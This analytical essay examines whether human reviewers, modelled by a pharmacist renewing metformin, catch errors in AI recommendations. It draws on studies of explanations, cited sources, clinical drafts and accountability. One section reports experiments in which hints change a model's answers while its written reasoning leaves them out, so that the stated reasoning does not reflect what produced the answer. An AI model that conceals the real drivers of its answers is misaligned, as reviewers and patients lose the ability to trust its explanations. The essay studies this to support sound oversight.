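If explanations make people complacent, a designer might leave part of them out so that people have to think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments on this idea. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network in which each link had a length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

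People accepted the most wrong suggestions with no explanation, fewer with a partial one, and the fewest with a full one. Leaving out part of the explanation made people do more of the thinking themselves, but it also made them worse at catching errors.

This result counts against the idea that more effort always means better checking. It fits the cost-benefit account, because a missing step makes an answer harder to verify. It is also consistent with Buçinca's finding that making participants wait or act first reduced overreliance compared with plain explanations, since her participants then got the whole explanation. Forced provenance review should therefore probably require the pharmacist to do something with the evidence, but make the evidence as complete and easy to compare as possible.

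Full explanations may have done well in these experiments because people could check them against what was already on screen. A person can add up the lengths along a suggested route, but an argument about a law question is much harder to verify.

### Do people open the sources?

Sources give a reviewer something to check beyond the AI's own account. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested them with 308 US adults, who each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented chatbot. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The researchers found that the sources were all real and relevant, and generally accurate.

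Each question had two possible answers, so anyone who rejected the chatbot's answer gave the opposite one. The table shows how often people did this.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

The researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so the chatbot's wrong answers often looked more plausible than its right ones. Without sources, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. Sources reversed this, which suggests they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations mostly made people more willing to agree with the chatbot.

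The last row is the most relevant to provenance review, which would normally show both reasoning and sources. People who saw both caught only 23.1% of the wrong answers, barely more than people who saw the answer alone. Seeing both mainly helped them reject fewer right answers.

Most participants (189 of 308, or 61%) never clicked on a source, and participants opened at least one source for only 26% of the answers that had them. When the chatbot was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they had sources but didn't open any, and 19.5% if they had no sources. They spent about twice as long on questions where they opened a source.

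These figures weaken the case for a rule that disables the approve button until the reviewer opens the source. The participants who opened the source chose to, presumably out of curiosity or suspicion, and 63% of them still accepted the wrong answer. People who open it only to unlock a button would probably read less carefully. The questions were hard and the participants had no professional duty to get them right, so a pharmacist might do much better, but the experiment gives no reason to assume that a reviewer who opens a source has checked the answer against it.

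In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found even less checking. They let 303 people ask a chatbot anything they liked and rate how much they trusted each answer. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations taken at random from other people's questions.

Citations raised trust, and one citation raised it about as much as five. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. People checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Checking meant only hovering over a citation number, which displayed the web address, so the share of answers for which anyone read the source must have been lower.

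When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55 out of 10, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. A glance at the web address may have been enough to remove the unearned trust, though these ratings come from a small number of answers. People who checked also trusted the answers less in general, but they may have checked because they were already doubtful.

The two experiments are compatible because sources can reassure most readers while helping a minority find errors. Kim's participants were also more confident when they saw sources, even when the chatbot was wrong (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 without sources or an explanation).

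### Links to the exact passage

The cost-benefit account suggests that people would check more if a link took them straight to the relevant words. *HoT* (2025) tested something close to this with 63 students. Each student judged whether ten AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, spending up to two minutes on each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw highlights linking facts in the answer to facts in the question, while others saw the same answers without highlights.

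Highlights made students check answers faster but catch fewer of the wrong ones. With highlights, they took an average of 47 seconds instead of 62 and caught 55% of the wrong answers instead of 72%. They also accepted 84% of the right answers instead of 79%. Judging by how much the students varied, the drop in wrong answers caught is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller rise in right answers accepted could be.

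The AI chose the highlights itself, so they showed which facts it had used. They did not help students notice a fact it had overlooked or a mistake in how it combined the facts. A student who saw that every number in the answer matched one in the question may well have concluded that the answer was sound.

*HoT* argues that highlights would still make people more accurate overall in practice, because AI answers are usually right. The break-even formula for forcing steps supports this, since it shows that highlights improve overall accuracy whenever the AI is wrong less than about a quarter of the time. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of a safeguard, because it can rise even when reviewers miss more errors. If the pharmacist had the students' rates, highlights would reduce the correct renewals she wrongly stopped in a shift from about 84 to 61, but she would catch 2.2 of the four errors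 instead of 2.9, so more patients would get the wrong drug.

Showing sources in more detail can make people warier, but it may not change what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits an AI's answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims. It then marks claims the papers don't support and points the answer leaves out. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text, using this interface for one task and ordinary citations for another.

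The researchers trusted the AI significantly less with the detailed interface, but they didn't change its text any more than they did with ordinary citations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues blame limited time and a cluttered screen. However, they measured how much text people changed, and correcting a serious error may take only one word. The study is therefore weaker evidence that people missed errors than that lower trust doesn't lead to more rewriting.

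Users may also prefer a way of showing sources that doesn't help them find mistakes. In a small test in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people used a tool that traces an answer to its exact source text. They judged that it gave the right amount of information 82% of the time, far more often than ordinary retrieved passages did. But they were rating how well the passages supported the answers, and *HoT* shows that evidence that seems to support an answer can make errors harder to spot.

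*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) proposes guiding readers to the parts of a summary most likely to be wrong. It notes that ordinary citations give readers access to a source but don't show them where the problems might be. This guidance would save effort, but readers may then pay less attention to what the software hasn't marked.

### Clinicians reviewing AI drafts

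Clinicians already review a lot of AI-written text, including draft replies to patients' messages. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to look for errors in 1,570 such drafts. Clinicians had used 132 of them and discarded the rest. The checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one, so clinicians seem to have favoured better drafts.

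Discarded drafts contained 96% of all the errors, but clinicians discarded 92% of all the drafts, so the 96% figure is weak evidence that they were good at catching errors. Discarding a draft also doesn't show that someone found an error in it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports that clinicians made little use of drafts in real-world pilots and nearly always had to edit those they did use.

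Incomplete answers and wrong patient names were less common in the drafts that clinicians used than in those they didn't, possibly because clinicians noticed these errors and rejected the drafts. Some subtler clinical errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care, were slightly more common in the used drafts. Each increase was only one or two messages, and clinicians may have corrected the errors before sending. Still, the pattern is plausible, because clinicians can spot a wrong name by reading the draft, but to notice a missing warning they have to think of it themselves.

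Edits aren't good evidence that reviewers caught errors, either. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors supervised an AI that interviewed simulated patients and drafted notes and messages. They often edited the notes, most commonly the treatment plan, but an independent panel found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits. The drafts may have been good already, or the doctors may have changed things that didn't matter.

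Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *Editing with AI*, where nine eye doctors edited AI drafts to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The drafts were generally accurate, with occasional errors, and much of the editing adapted them to local practice and patients' expectations. The doctors showed some automation bias. When they told the AI what to change instead of editing the text themselves, they spent less effort but introduced new errors.

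Drafts can contain many more errors than the pharmacist's queue. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, examined notes from three commercial AI scribes, which write up medical consultations for a clinician to sign. About a quarter of the notes contained errors, not counting invented names and dates, which access to the patient's record would have prevented. This is only a base rate, so it doesn't show how many errors the signing clinicians would miss.

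Even the base rate of errors depends heavily on how researchers count them. Fox and colleagues used AI models to confirm or reject suspected errors, and changing only the models' instructions raised the share they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. An organisation avoids much of this problem if it tests its reviewers with errors it has planted.

### Faults that reviewers can see

Some of the explanations in Kim's experiment contradicted themselves. For example, the chatbot wrongly said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People rejected wrong answers 30.3% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 16.7% when it didn't. The contradictions helped, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers that came with one. To notice the contradiction about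 Brazil, they had to compare two numbers, which takes more effort than seeing a line cross a wall.

Missing steps are probably even harder to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in flawed AI reasoning depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion. When the AI left out a step, people sometimes assumed it was too obvious to mention. The metformin panel goes from a score of 58 to "kidney function is adequate" without stating the assumption that a fourteen-month-old test still describes the patient. A pharmacist who expects to approve the renewal has little reason to question that assumption. The stated reasoning also may not be what produced the recommendation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) concludes that such reasoning is better for flagging unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

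A link to the exact source wouldn't expose the metformin error either. The pharmacist would open a genuine laboratory report, confirm the score of 58, and feel more confident about approving the renewal. She would be much more likely to catch the error if the screen showed the laboratory's latest score next to the one the AI used, because she could see the conflict without first suspecting a problem.

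## Which errors can a review of inputs and stated reasoning reveal?

Most people in Kim's experiment never opened a source. But even a pharmacist who reads every source carefully will miss some of the AI's errors, because the material she is shown contains no evidence against them. Whether a careful review can catch an error depends on where the error arose.

### Five ways a renewal can go wrong

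To recommend a renewal, an AI system has to find the right records, read them correctly and draw a conclusion. It usually writes out its reasons too. The table shows an error at each of these steps, using versions of the invented metformin case. Doctors avoid metformin when the kidney score is below 30. In every version, the AI recommends renewal.

| Error | What has happened | Question that would expose it | Where the answer is |
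| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong or outdated input | The panel shows a score of 58 from fourteen months ago; last week's score was 24 | Is this the patient's latest result? | Laboratory record |
| Relevant input never consulted | The panel shows a correct, recent score of 58, but the AI never opened a hospital letter telling the patient to stop metformin | What should the AI have looked at that isn't listed? | Rest of the patient's record, or outside it |
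| Input misread, or source doesn't support the claim | The panel gives last week's score as 58, but the report it cites says 24; 58 is the patient's age | Does the source say this? | Cited report |
| Faulty inference from correct inputs | The panel shows last week's score of 24 and concludes that kidney function is adequate | Does the conclusion follow? | The panel, if it states the limit of 30 |
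| Stated reasoning that didn't produce the answer | The panel cites a correct, recent score of 58, but the AI would have recommended renewal at any score because earlier renewals went through | Would the recommendation change if the score were 24? | Tests of the AI |

The pharmacist's original problem, the outdated score, also involves a missing input, last week's result. Here, though, she can see that the score is old if the panel prints the test date. An old score isn't necessarily wrong, so she has to look up the latest one to find out. If the laboratory had mixed up two patients' blood samples, its own record would also be wrong, and she would probably need a repeat test to discover the error.

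Reviewing inputs and stated reasoning should work best when the AI has misread an input, because the cited source contains everything the reviewer needs to spot the error. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* lists several examples. One AI summary reported an examination finding as positive when it was negative. Another described a patient as a former smoker when the patient was a former drinker who had never smoked.

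In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary of a simulated patient's record attributed an increase in the diabetes drug metformin to "worsening control". According to the record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and the repeat blood-sugar test hadn't been done yet. A reviewer who confirmed only that the dose had increased would have missed the invented reason.

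A faulty inference can be just as easy to spot. Anyone who sees a score of 24 next to a minimum of 30 can tell that "adequate" is wrong, but if the panel omits the minimum, the pharmacist has to know it. Many real decisions also depend on several drugs and conditions at once, and a bad inference may then be as hard to spot as the clinically wrong orders that nurses missed in White's study.

### Why missing inputs are the hardest to find

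Suppose the AI never opened the hospital letter telling the patient to stop metformin. The panel lists a kidney score, its date and the dosing guideline. The pharmacist can check all three against their sources and find them correct. The panel would look the same if the letter didn't exist, so she couldn't detect the omission by reading the panel more carefully.

To notice that the AI missed an input, the reviewer needs a list of what it should have consulted. That list must come from her own knowledge, a checklist or the patient's full record.

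Omissions seem to be common in AI summaries of medical records. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, analysed ten physicians' written comments on 147 summaries. The physicians reported missing information 46 times and invented or erroneous information five times. One said that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarised notes mentioned it. That omission would matter a great deal to someone renewing a metformin prescription, because the drug can be unsafe for people with severe kidney disease.

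Kahl and colleagues point out that missing information is harder to detect, so the true gap between omissions and inventions may be even wider. But a summary has to leave something out, and some comments may reflect a physician's preference rather than a dangerous omission. Kahl and colleagues also cite a study of 450 clinical notes with a much smaller gap, in which the rate was 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for invented information.

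Some information never reached the AI. The tool used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 that could handle only about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and one physician complained that it had summarised just two notes. Newer models can take in far more text, so this problem should be rarer now. They can still overlook something in a long record, and they can't use information they were never given, such as a letter that another hospital didn't send.

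Software could narrow the gap by listing relevant records that the AI didn't use, such as "two hospital letters since the last renewal, neither opened". The list should come from the system's log of what it retrieved, because an AI's own account of its sources could also be incomplete. Even a reliable log only shows that the system gave the AI a document, not that the AI took it into account, as the missing transplant assessment illustrates.

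Reviewers can also learn what a particular kind of AI tends to leave out. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI-written consultation notes most often omitted patients' social circumstances, normal findings and reported symptoms, and suggests that clinicians focus their review on those areas. Checking for common omissions would be more manageable for the pharmacist than looking for anything that might be missing, though she could still miss an unusual one.

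### Does the written reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. Reasoning can be accurate and persuasive without being faithful. For example, a manager might turn down an applicant for arriving late, then write that another candidate had better qualifications. If the other candidate really was better qualified, someone checking the file would find nothing wrong.

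Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking the model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that hints could change a model's answer even when its reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

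Young's experiment covered 12 models with freely downloadable weights, 498 questions and six types of hint. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 changed answers that Young scored. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints and different scoring explain part of the increase. Scoring the same answers a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. In all the experiments, models often left out something that changed their answer, but the results don't establish a reliable rate.

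One of Young's hints, a claim that the model had picked the same answer in an earlier conversation, is especially relevant to repeat prescriptions. Models acknowledged this hint only 35.5% of the time, less than any other hint in the main comparison. A renewal also comes with a history of approvals, which could influence an AI without appearing in its stated reasons. However, the hint changed only about 11% of answers, and some of those changes may have been due to chance, in which case the models had nothing to acknowledge.

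How much the pharmacist learns also depends on whether she can see the model's preliminary reasoning or only its final answer. Young searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. If the approval screen shows only the recommendation and a short justification, the 28.6% figure is the better guide to what she would learn.

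Medical questions produced similar results. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. Without hints, the models got 86% to 92% right. When given a hint that a wrong option was correct, they chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned these hints 51% of the time, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

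The models may have treated such a blunt statement as an instruction, and patient records seldom contain anything like it. Newer models have also replaced all three. The high rate of wrong answers therefore isn't a good estimate of how easily a pharmacy's AI would be misled. The more important result for a reviewer is that two of the three models hardly mentioned in their explanations what had changed their answers.

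### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. Any short account of a complicated calculation leaves things out, but the reasons it gives may still have contributed to the answer. They had three small models answer the same questions repeatedly. When the hint came from a supposed professor, in close to 90% of cases one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts.

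The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts barely helped with hints that the researchers had put in the question's metadata or marked with black squares. A pharmacist therefore couldn't count on finding a hidden influence by asking the AI to explain itself again. Zaman and Srivastava are right to distinguish misleading explanations from merely brief ones, but the distinction makes little difference to her, because she can't see an omitted influence in either case.

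Another test is to remove something the model cited and check whether the answer changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) did this with 150 medical exam questions and six models, most of them small or older. Removing a cited clinical concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. They conclude that clinicians should treat AI explanations as "hypotheses about reasoning rather than evidence of reasoning".

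That conclusion is reasonable, but the 23.3% figure probably makes the explanations look worse than they are. A good doctor who cites four signs of pneumonia would still diagnose it if one were missing. This could also explain why removing a concept changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones (21.2% vs. 39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts, but correct answers may just have more evidence behind them.

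For the metformin AI, replacing the kidney score would be a clearer test than deleting it. A pharmacy could copy a patient's record, change a recent score of 58 to 24, and run the AI again. If the AI still recommends renewal and cites adequate kidney function, the score evidently isn't affecting the recommendation as the explanation implies. The pharmacist can't do this for 400 renewals a shift, but whoever maintains the system could do it for a sample.

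Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better pretraining and some design changes help models solve problems without writing out their reasoning.

A renewal can be right even if the AI's stated reasoning is unfaithful. If the kidney score is correct and recent, nothing relevant is missing and the argument is sound, the patient can have the metformin however the AI reached its answer. But unfaithful reasoning can endanger later patients. After reading hundreds of sensible explanations about kidney scores, the pharmacist may trust the AI to react to a low score when it has actually been following past approvals. An AI that settles on "renew" for some other reason may also be more likely to cite the facts that support renewal and leave out those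 that don't.

### What can the pharmacist truthfully sign?

The pharmacist can attest only to what she did and what she concluded, whatever the legal effect of her signature. She can truthfully sign "I compared the kidney score on the panel with the laboratory's latest result" because she knows whether she made the comparison. If she also has to enter the latest score and its date, someone else can check her statement later.

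A reviewer can't truthfully sign "I have verified how the AI reached its recommendation", because even if she agrees with the stated argument, she can't observe whether it produced the answer. Such wording might also do harm, since people who routinely sign statements they can't know to be true may stop taking the other statements on the screen literally.

The statement "I have considered all relevant information" has a similar flaw, because the reviewer can't know what she hasn't seen. She could instead sign "I checked the hospital letters received since the last renewal and found no instruction to stop metformin". This covers less, but she can complete the search it describes, and it makes clear which records she didn't search.

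The ICO's draft guidance says reviewers should take into account the data and factors behind a decision. The pharmacist can do this for the factors shown on the panel, but she cannot confirm that the AI based its recommendation on them.

She can also attest to her own judgement, as in "with a score of 58 last week, I consider it safe to continue metformin". Naming the score and its date at least makes her look at the facts her judgement depends on, though a vaguer statement that the renewal is "clinically appropriate" could be just as honest.

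Any statement about how the AI behaves should come from the people who test it. For example, they could attest that they replaced normal kidney scores with dangerously low ones in 200 copied records, and report how many times the AI still recommended renewal.

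## Does being answerable for the signature lead to more checking?

When the pharmacist signs that she compared two kidney scores, she also takes responsibility for the renewal. If the metformin harms the patient, her name is on the record. Employers hope that knowing this will make her check more carefully, even where the software can't force her to.

*Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* describes how this might work. People who expect to justify a choice to a legitimate audience whose preferences they don't fully know tend to consider more alternatives, criticise their own reasoning and go through the evidence more systematically. A pharmacist who imagines a colleague asking how she knew the patient's kidneys were fine might look up the latest test to have an answer ready.

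### When does accountability improve judgement?

Most kinds of accountability don't improve judgement, the psychologist Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*. In his experiments, accountability helped when people knew before deciding that they would have to answer to someone. They also had to respect that person, be unsure of the person's views, and feel no pressure to defend something they had already said or done.

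Signing off AI recommendations meets only some of these conditions. The pharmacist knows in advance that her name will be on the renewal, but she can probably guess that her manager wants 400 renewals by the end of the shift. Tetlock says that people often cope with accountability by moving towards their audience's views. Being questioned about a renewal she has already approved may also make her defensive, because people who have to answer for something they can't undo tend to look for reasons they were right. A pharmacy might do better to have a respected colleague discuss a few randomly chosen renewals with her each week, as long as she knows this before she reviews them and the colleague doesn't seem to want a particular answer.

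What the reviewer has to answer for also matters. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) distinguishes outcome accountability, which judges people on whether they were right, from process accountability, which judges them on how they reached their decision. Forced provenance review is mostly process accountability. Supporters of process accountability argue that blaming people for results they couldn't control is unfair and demoralising. Critics reply that process rules can turn into bureaucratic rituals, with people putting their effort into looking rigorous.

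People can also game outcome accountability. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who were paid bonuses for earnings growth and produced it by changing when they shipped goods and paid for services. A pharmacy that judged its staff on their errors would have a more basic problem, because it never learns about most of them. If only one missed error in 50 were traced to the pharmacist, the threat of blame would give her little reason to spend another minute on a renewal.

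Accountability can also make people more averse to risk and ambiguity, according to experiments that Tetlock and Mellers cite. A pharmacist worried about blame might stop more correct renewals as well as more wrong ones.

### Students and pilots with an automated aid

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simulated flight to test whether accountability reduces automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the task. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges for events that required them to press a button. An automated aid announced events and told the students what to do. Students made an omission error if they missed an event that the aid hadn't announced, and a commission error if they followed an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

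Both errors were common in an experiment Skitka reports in which students were not held accountable. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew the gauges were always right and the aid wasn't.

In the 2000 experiment, the researchers told some students they would have to justify their overall performance and others the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups showed less automation bias than students who weren't accountable. Making students answer for their response speed or how well they tracked a target didn't reduce the bias. That is a bad sign for the pharmacist, because her daily quota makes her answerable for speed.

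Experienced professionals responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots are also already responsible for passengers' lives, so making them accountable in an experiment may have added little. Added accountability may also have little effect on a pharmacist who already worries about her patients.

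A small study, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, is more encouraging. Its 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the worse aid made more errors, but only if they weren't held accountable. Both aids were far less reliable than the pharmacist's AI, so the students had many more chances to learn that checking was worthwhile.

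The experiment closest to an attestation box found no benefit from telling people they were responsible for a decision. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had participants select job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. The researchers told some participants that they were responsible for the decision, warned others that the system could make errors, and gave the rest only general information. The warning led participants to check the AI's recommendations more, but the statement about responsibility did not. Participants who checked more also tended to choose better applicants.

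Telling someone that she is responsible probably has less effect than telling her that somebody will ask her to explain herself, which would make these results compatible with Skitka's. A box that reads "I take responsibility for this renewal" only tells her that she is responsible.

Research on other kinds of judgement gives no reason to expect a dependable effect either. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that accountability didn't reduce bias in moral judgements. It also cites a meta-analysis of performance ratings in which the effect of accountability varied greatly, depending partly on who held the raters accountable and whether the raters had to justify their ratings or were only identifiable.

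### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

The best evidence from real work comes from a randomised trial that Meeker and colleagues published in JAMA in 2016. It covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, and aimed to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for illnesses that antibiotics don't treat, such as colds and flu. All the clinicians received education about the prescribing guidelines. The researchers then tested three measures, alone and in combination:

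- **Suggested alternatives:** the software proposed treatments other than antibiotics.
- **Accountable justification:** the software asked clinicians to type a reason for prescribing the antibiotic, which then appeared in the patient's record. If they typed nothing, the record said "no justification given". They could avoid the note by cancelling the prescription.
- **Peer comparison:** a monthly email compared each clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with the rates of the best performers.

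The table shows the share of these visits that ended with an antibiotic prescription. The last two columns come from a follow-up study described in CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. That study analysed the data separately, so its starting rates differ slightly from those at 18 months.

| Group | Start of trial | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with controls | Once measures ended | One year later |
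| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controls | 24.1% | 13.1% | – | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Inappropriate antibiotic prescribing fell 7 percentage points more among clinicians who had to write a justification than among controls (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1 points). That is a substantial effect in ordinary practice, and it was still present after 18 months. Clinicians have typed gibberish to dismiss drug alerts, but these justifications went into a record that colleagues and patients could read, which may be why requiring them worked.

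Prescribing also fell by 11 points among the controls, who saw no prompts. Part of this drop was a long-term trend, and some may have come from the education or from knowing that researchers were watching. In a smaller pilot trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the rate also fell across all the clinicians, from 24.7% to 5.2%, and none of the three measures had a significant effect on these prescriptions. If taking part in a study makes everyone feel accountable, both trials may understate the effect of accountability.

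Most of the benefit disappeared in the year after the prompts stopped. The justification group began that year 8.1 points below the controls and ended it 1.6 points below, a difference that was no longer significant. The peer comparison group still had a significantly lower rate than the controls. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have quickly noticed that the prompts were gone, whereas peer comparison may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves. The prompt was still working when the researchers removed it, so the relapse doesn't show that people get used to it. The relapse does suggest that a pharmacy couldn't train its staff by having them write reasons for a few months and then dropping the requirement.

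There are two reasons not to expect the same benefit in the pharmacist's queue. First, the trial recorded 16,959 relevant visits in 18 months, or about four a month for each clinician, so the prompt must have been fairly rare. Four hundred justifications a shift would be a much heavier burden. Second, the trial counted only prescriptions for illnesses where an antibiotic is the wrong treatment, so anything that discouraged prescribing would have looked like a success. It doesn't show whether clinicians got better at telling good prescriptions from bad ones, as the pharmacist must.

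*Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of randomised trials in children, found that measures with accountability and performance feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than other approaches. The review groups accountability with feedback, so it can't show how much a signature or written reason would achieve without feedback.

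### Lawyers who signed invented citations

Lawyers are a good test of whether answerability alone guarantees checking, because they already work under a strict attestation rule. Under Rule 11 of the US federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. A judge can fine a lawyer who breaks the rule, and the opposing side has a strong incentive to look for mistakes.

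In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and it invented several court decisions. He wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague signed the filing. The colleague didn't check whether the cases existed. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. If the signer reviewed the research at all, he was strongly inclined to accept it, because he had no reason to doubt his colleague's work.

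The case was widely publicised, but similar filings kept appearing. By the end of 2025, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed more than 500 cases worldwide in which courts had dealt with material invented by AI, though many involved people without a lawyer. The growth doesn't show that sanctions fail to deter. Far more people were using AI for legal work by then, so the share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases could have fallen while the total rose.

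Large firms with plenty of staff to check citations have made the same mistake. Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a 2026 opinion post on an EU-hosted forum, discusses how Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious US law firms, filed court papers citing cases invented by AI. The post calls this conclusive proof that no human review can catch AI's errors.

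A single failure can't prove that. We can't estimate how often lawyers catch invented citations, because the ones they remove before filing never reach a court. The known cases also have no comparison group, so they don't show whether lawyers would have checked even less if they hadn't had to sign. They do show that attestation can fail even when the check is easy, since anyone can look up whether a case exists. The pharmacist's check is harder, and she has no opposing lawyer looking for mistakes in her renewals.

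### Insurance doctors who signed in batches

The US health insurer Cigna is a more extreme example. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims where the test or treatment didn't match the listed diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to reject a batch of 50.

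The invented pharmacist's 72 seconds are long by comparison. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, and a one-minute review of each would take 5,000 hours. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account, saying that the software was a simple sorting tool that didn't use AI, that it helped pay doctors faster, and that patients had already received the care in question.

The speed is strong evidence that the doctors weren't reading individual files, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong. If the software applied a clear rule correctly, most of the denials may have followed Cigna's policy. ProPublica also reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so a doctor who signed a wrong denial would rarely have heard about it.

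Working conditions probably mattered more than the doctors' sense of responsibility. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets push people to accept results routinely instead of scrutinising them. An employer that lets doctors sign off denials in batches makes it clear that it expects little checking. As with the court filings, nobody compared these doctors with similar doctors who didn't have to sign, so we can't tell from this case how much difference a signature makes.

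### Who takes the blame?

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when organisations follow them. In a 2022 study of 41 policies on government algorithms, he wrote that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies then make flawed systems seem acceptable, because officials can say that a person has the final word. They also let the agencies and companies responsible for a system shift the blame to its operators.

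The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that guidelines and interface messages for AI agents tell users to audit, review and double-check the output, while the tools needed to do so effectively are "virtually absent".

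The pharmacist's employer chose the AI, set the quota and left her 72 seconds for each renewal, but she signs the metformin renewal. If she concludes that the attestation exists mainly to protect her employer, it may even lead her to check less. According to a research review quoted by Beck, people may disengage from a task when they feel that an illegitimate audience is trying to influence them.

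The main reply to Green is that somebody should answer for each decision, and that a named signer is easier to hold to account than a large organisation. The accountability experiments suggest that the prospect of a fine or a lost licence should deter at least some carelessness. Having a named signer also helps the person harmed get an explanation and a remedy. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge could question and fine particular people because a lawyer had vouched for the filing.

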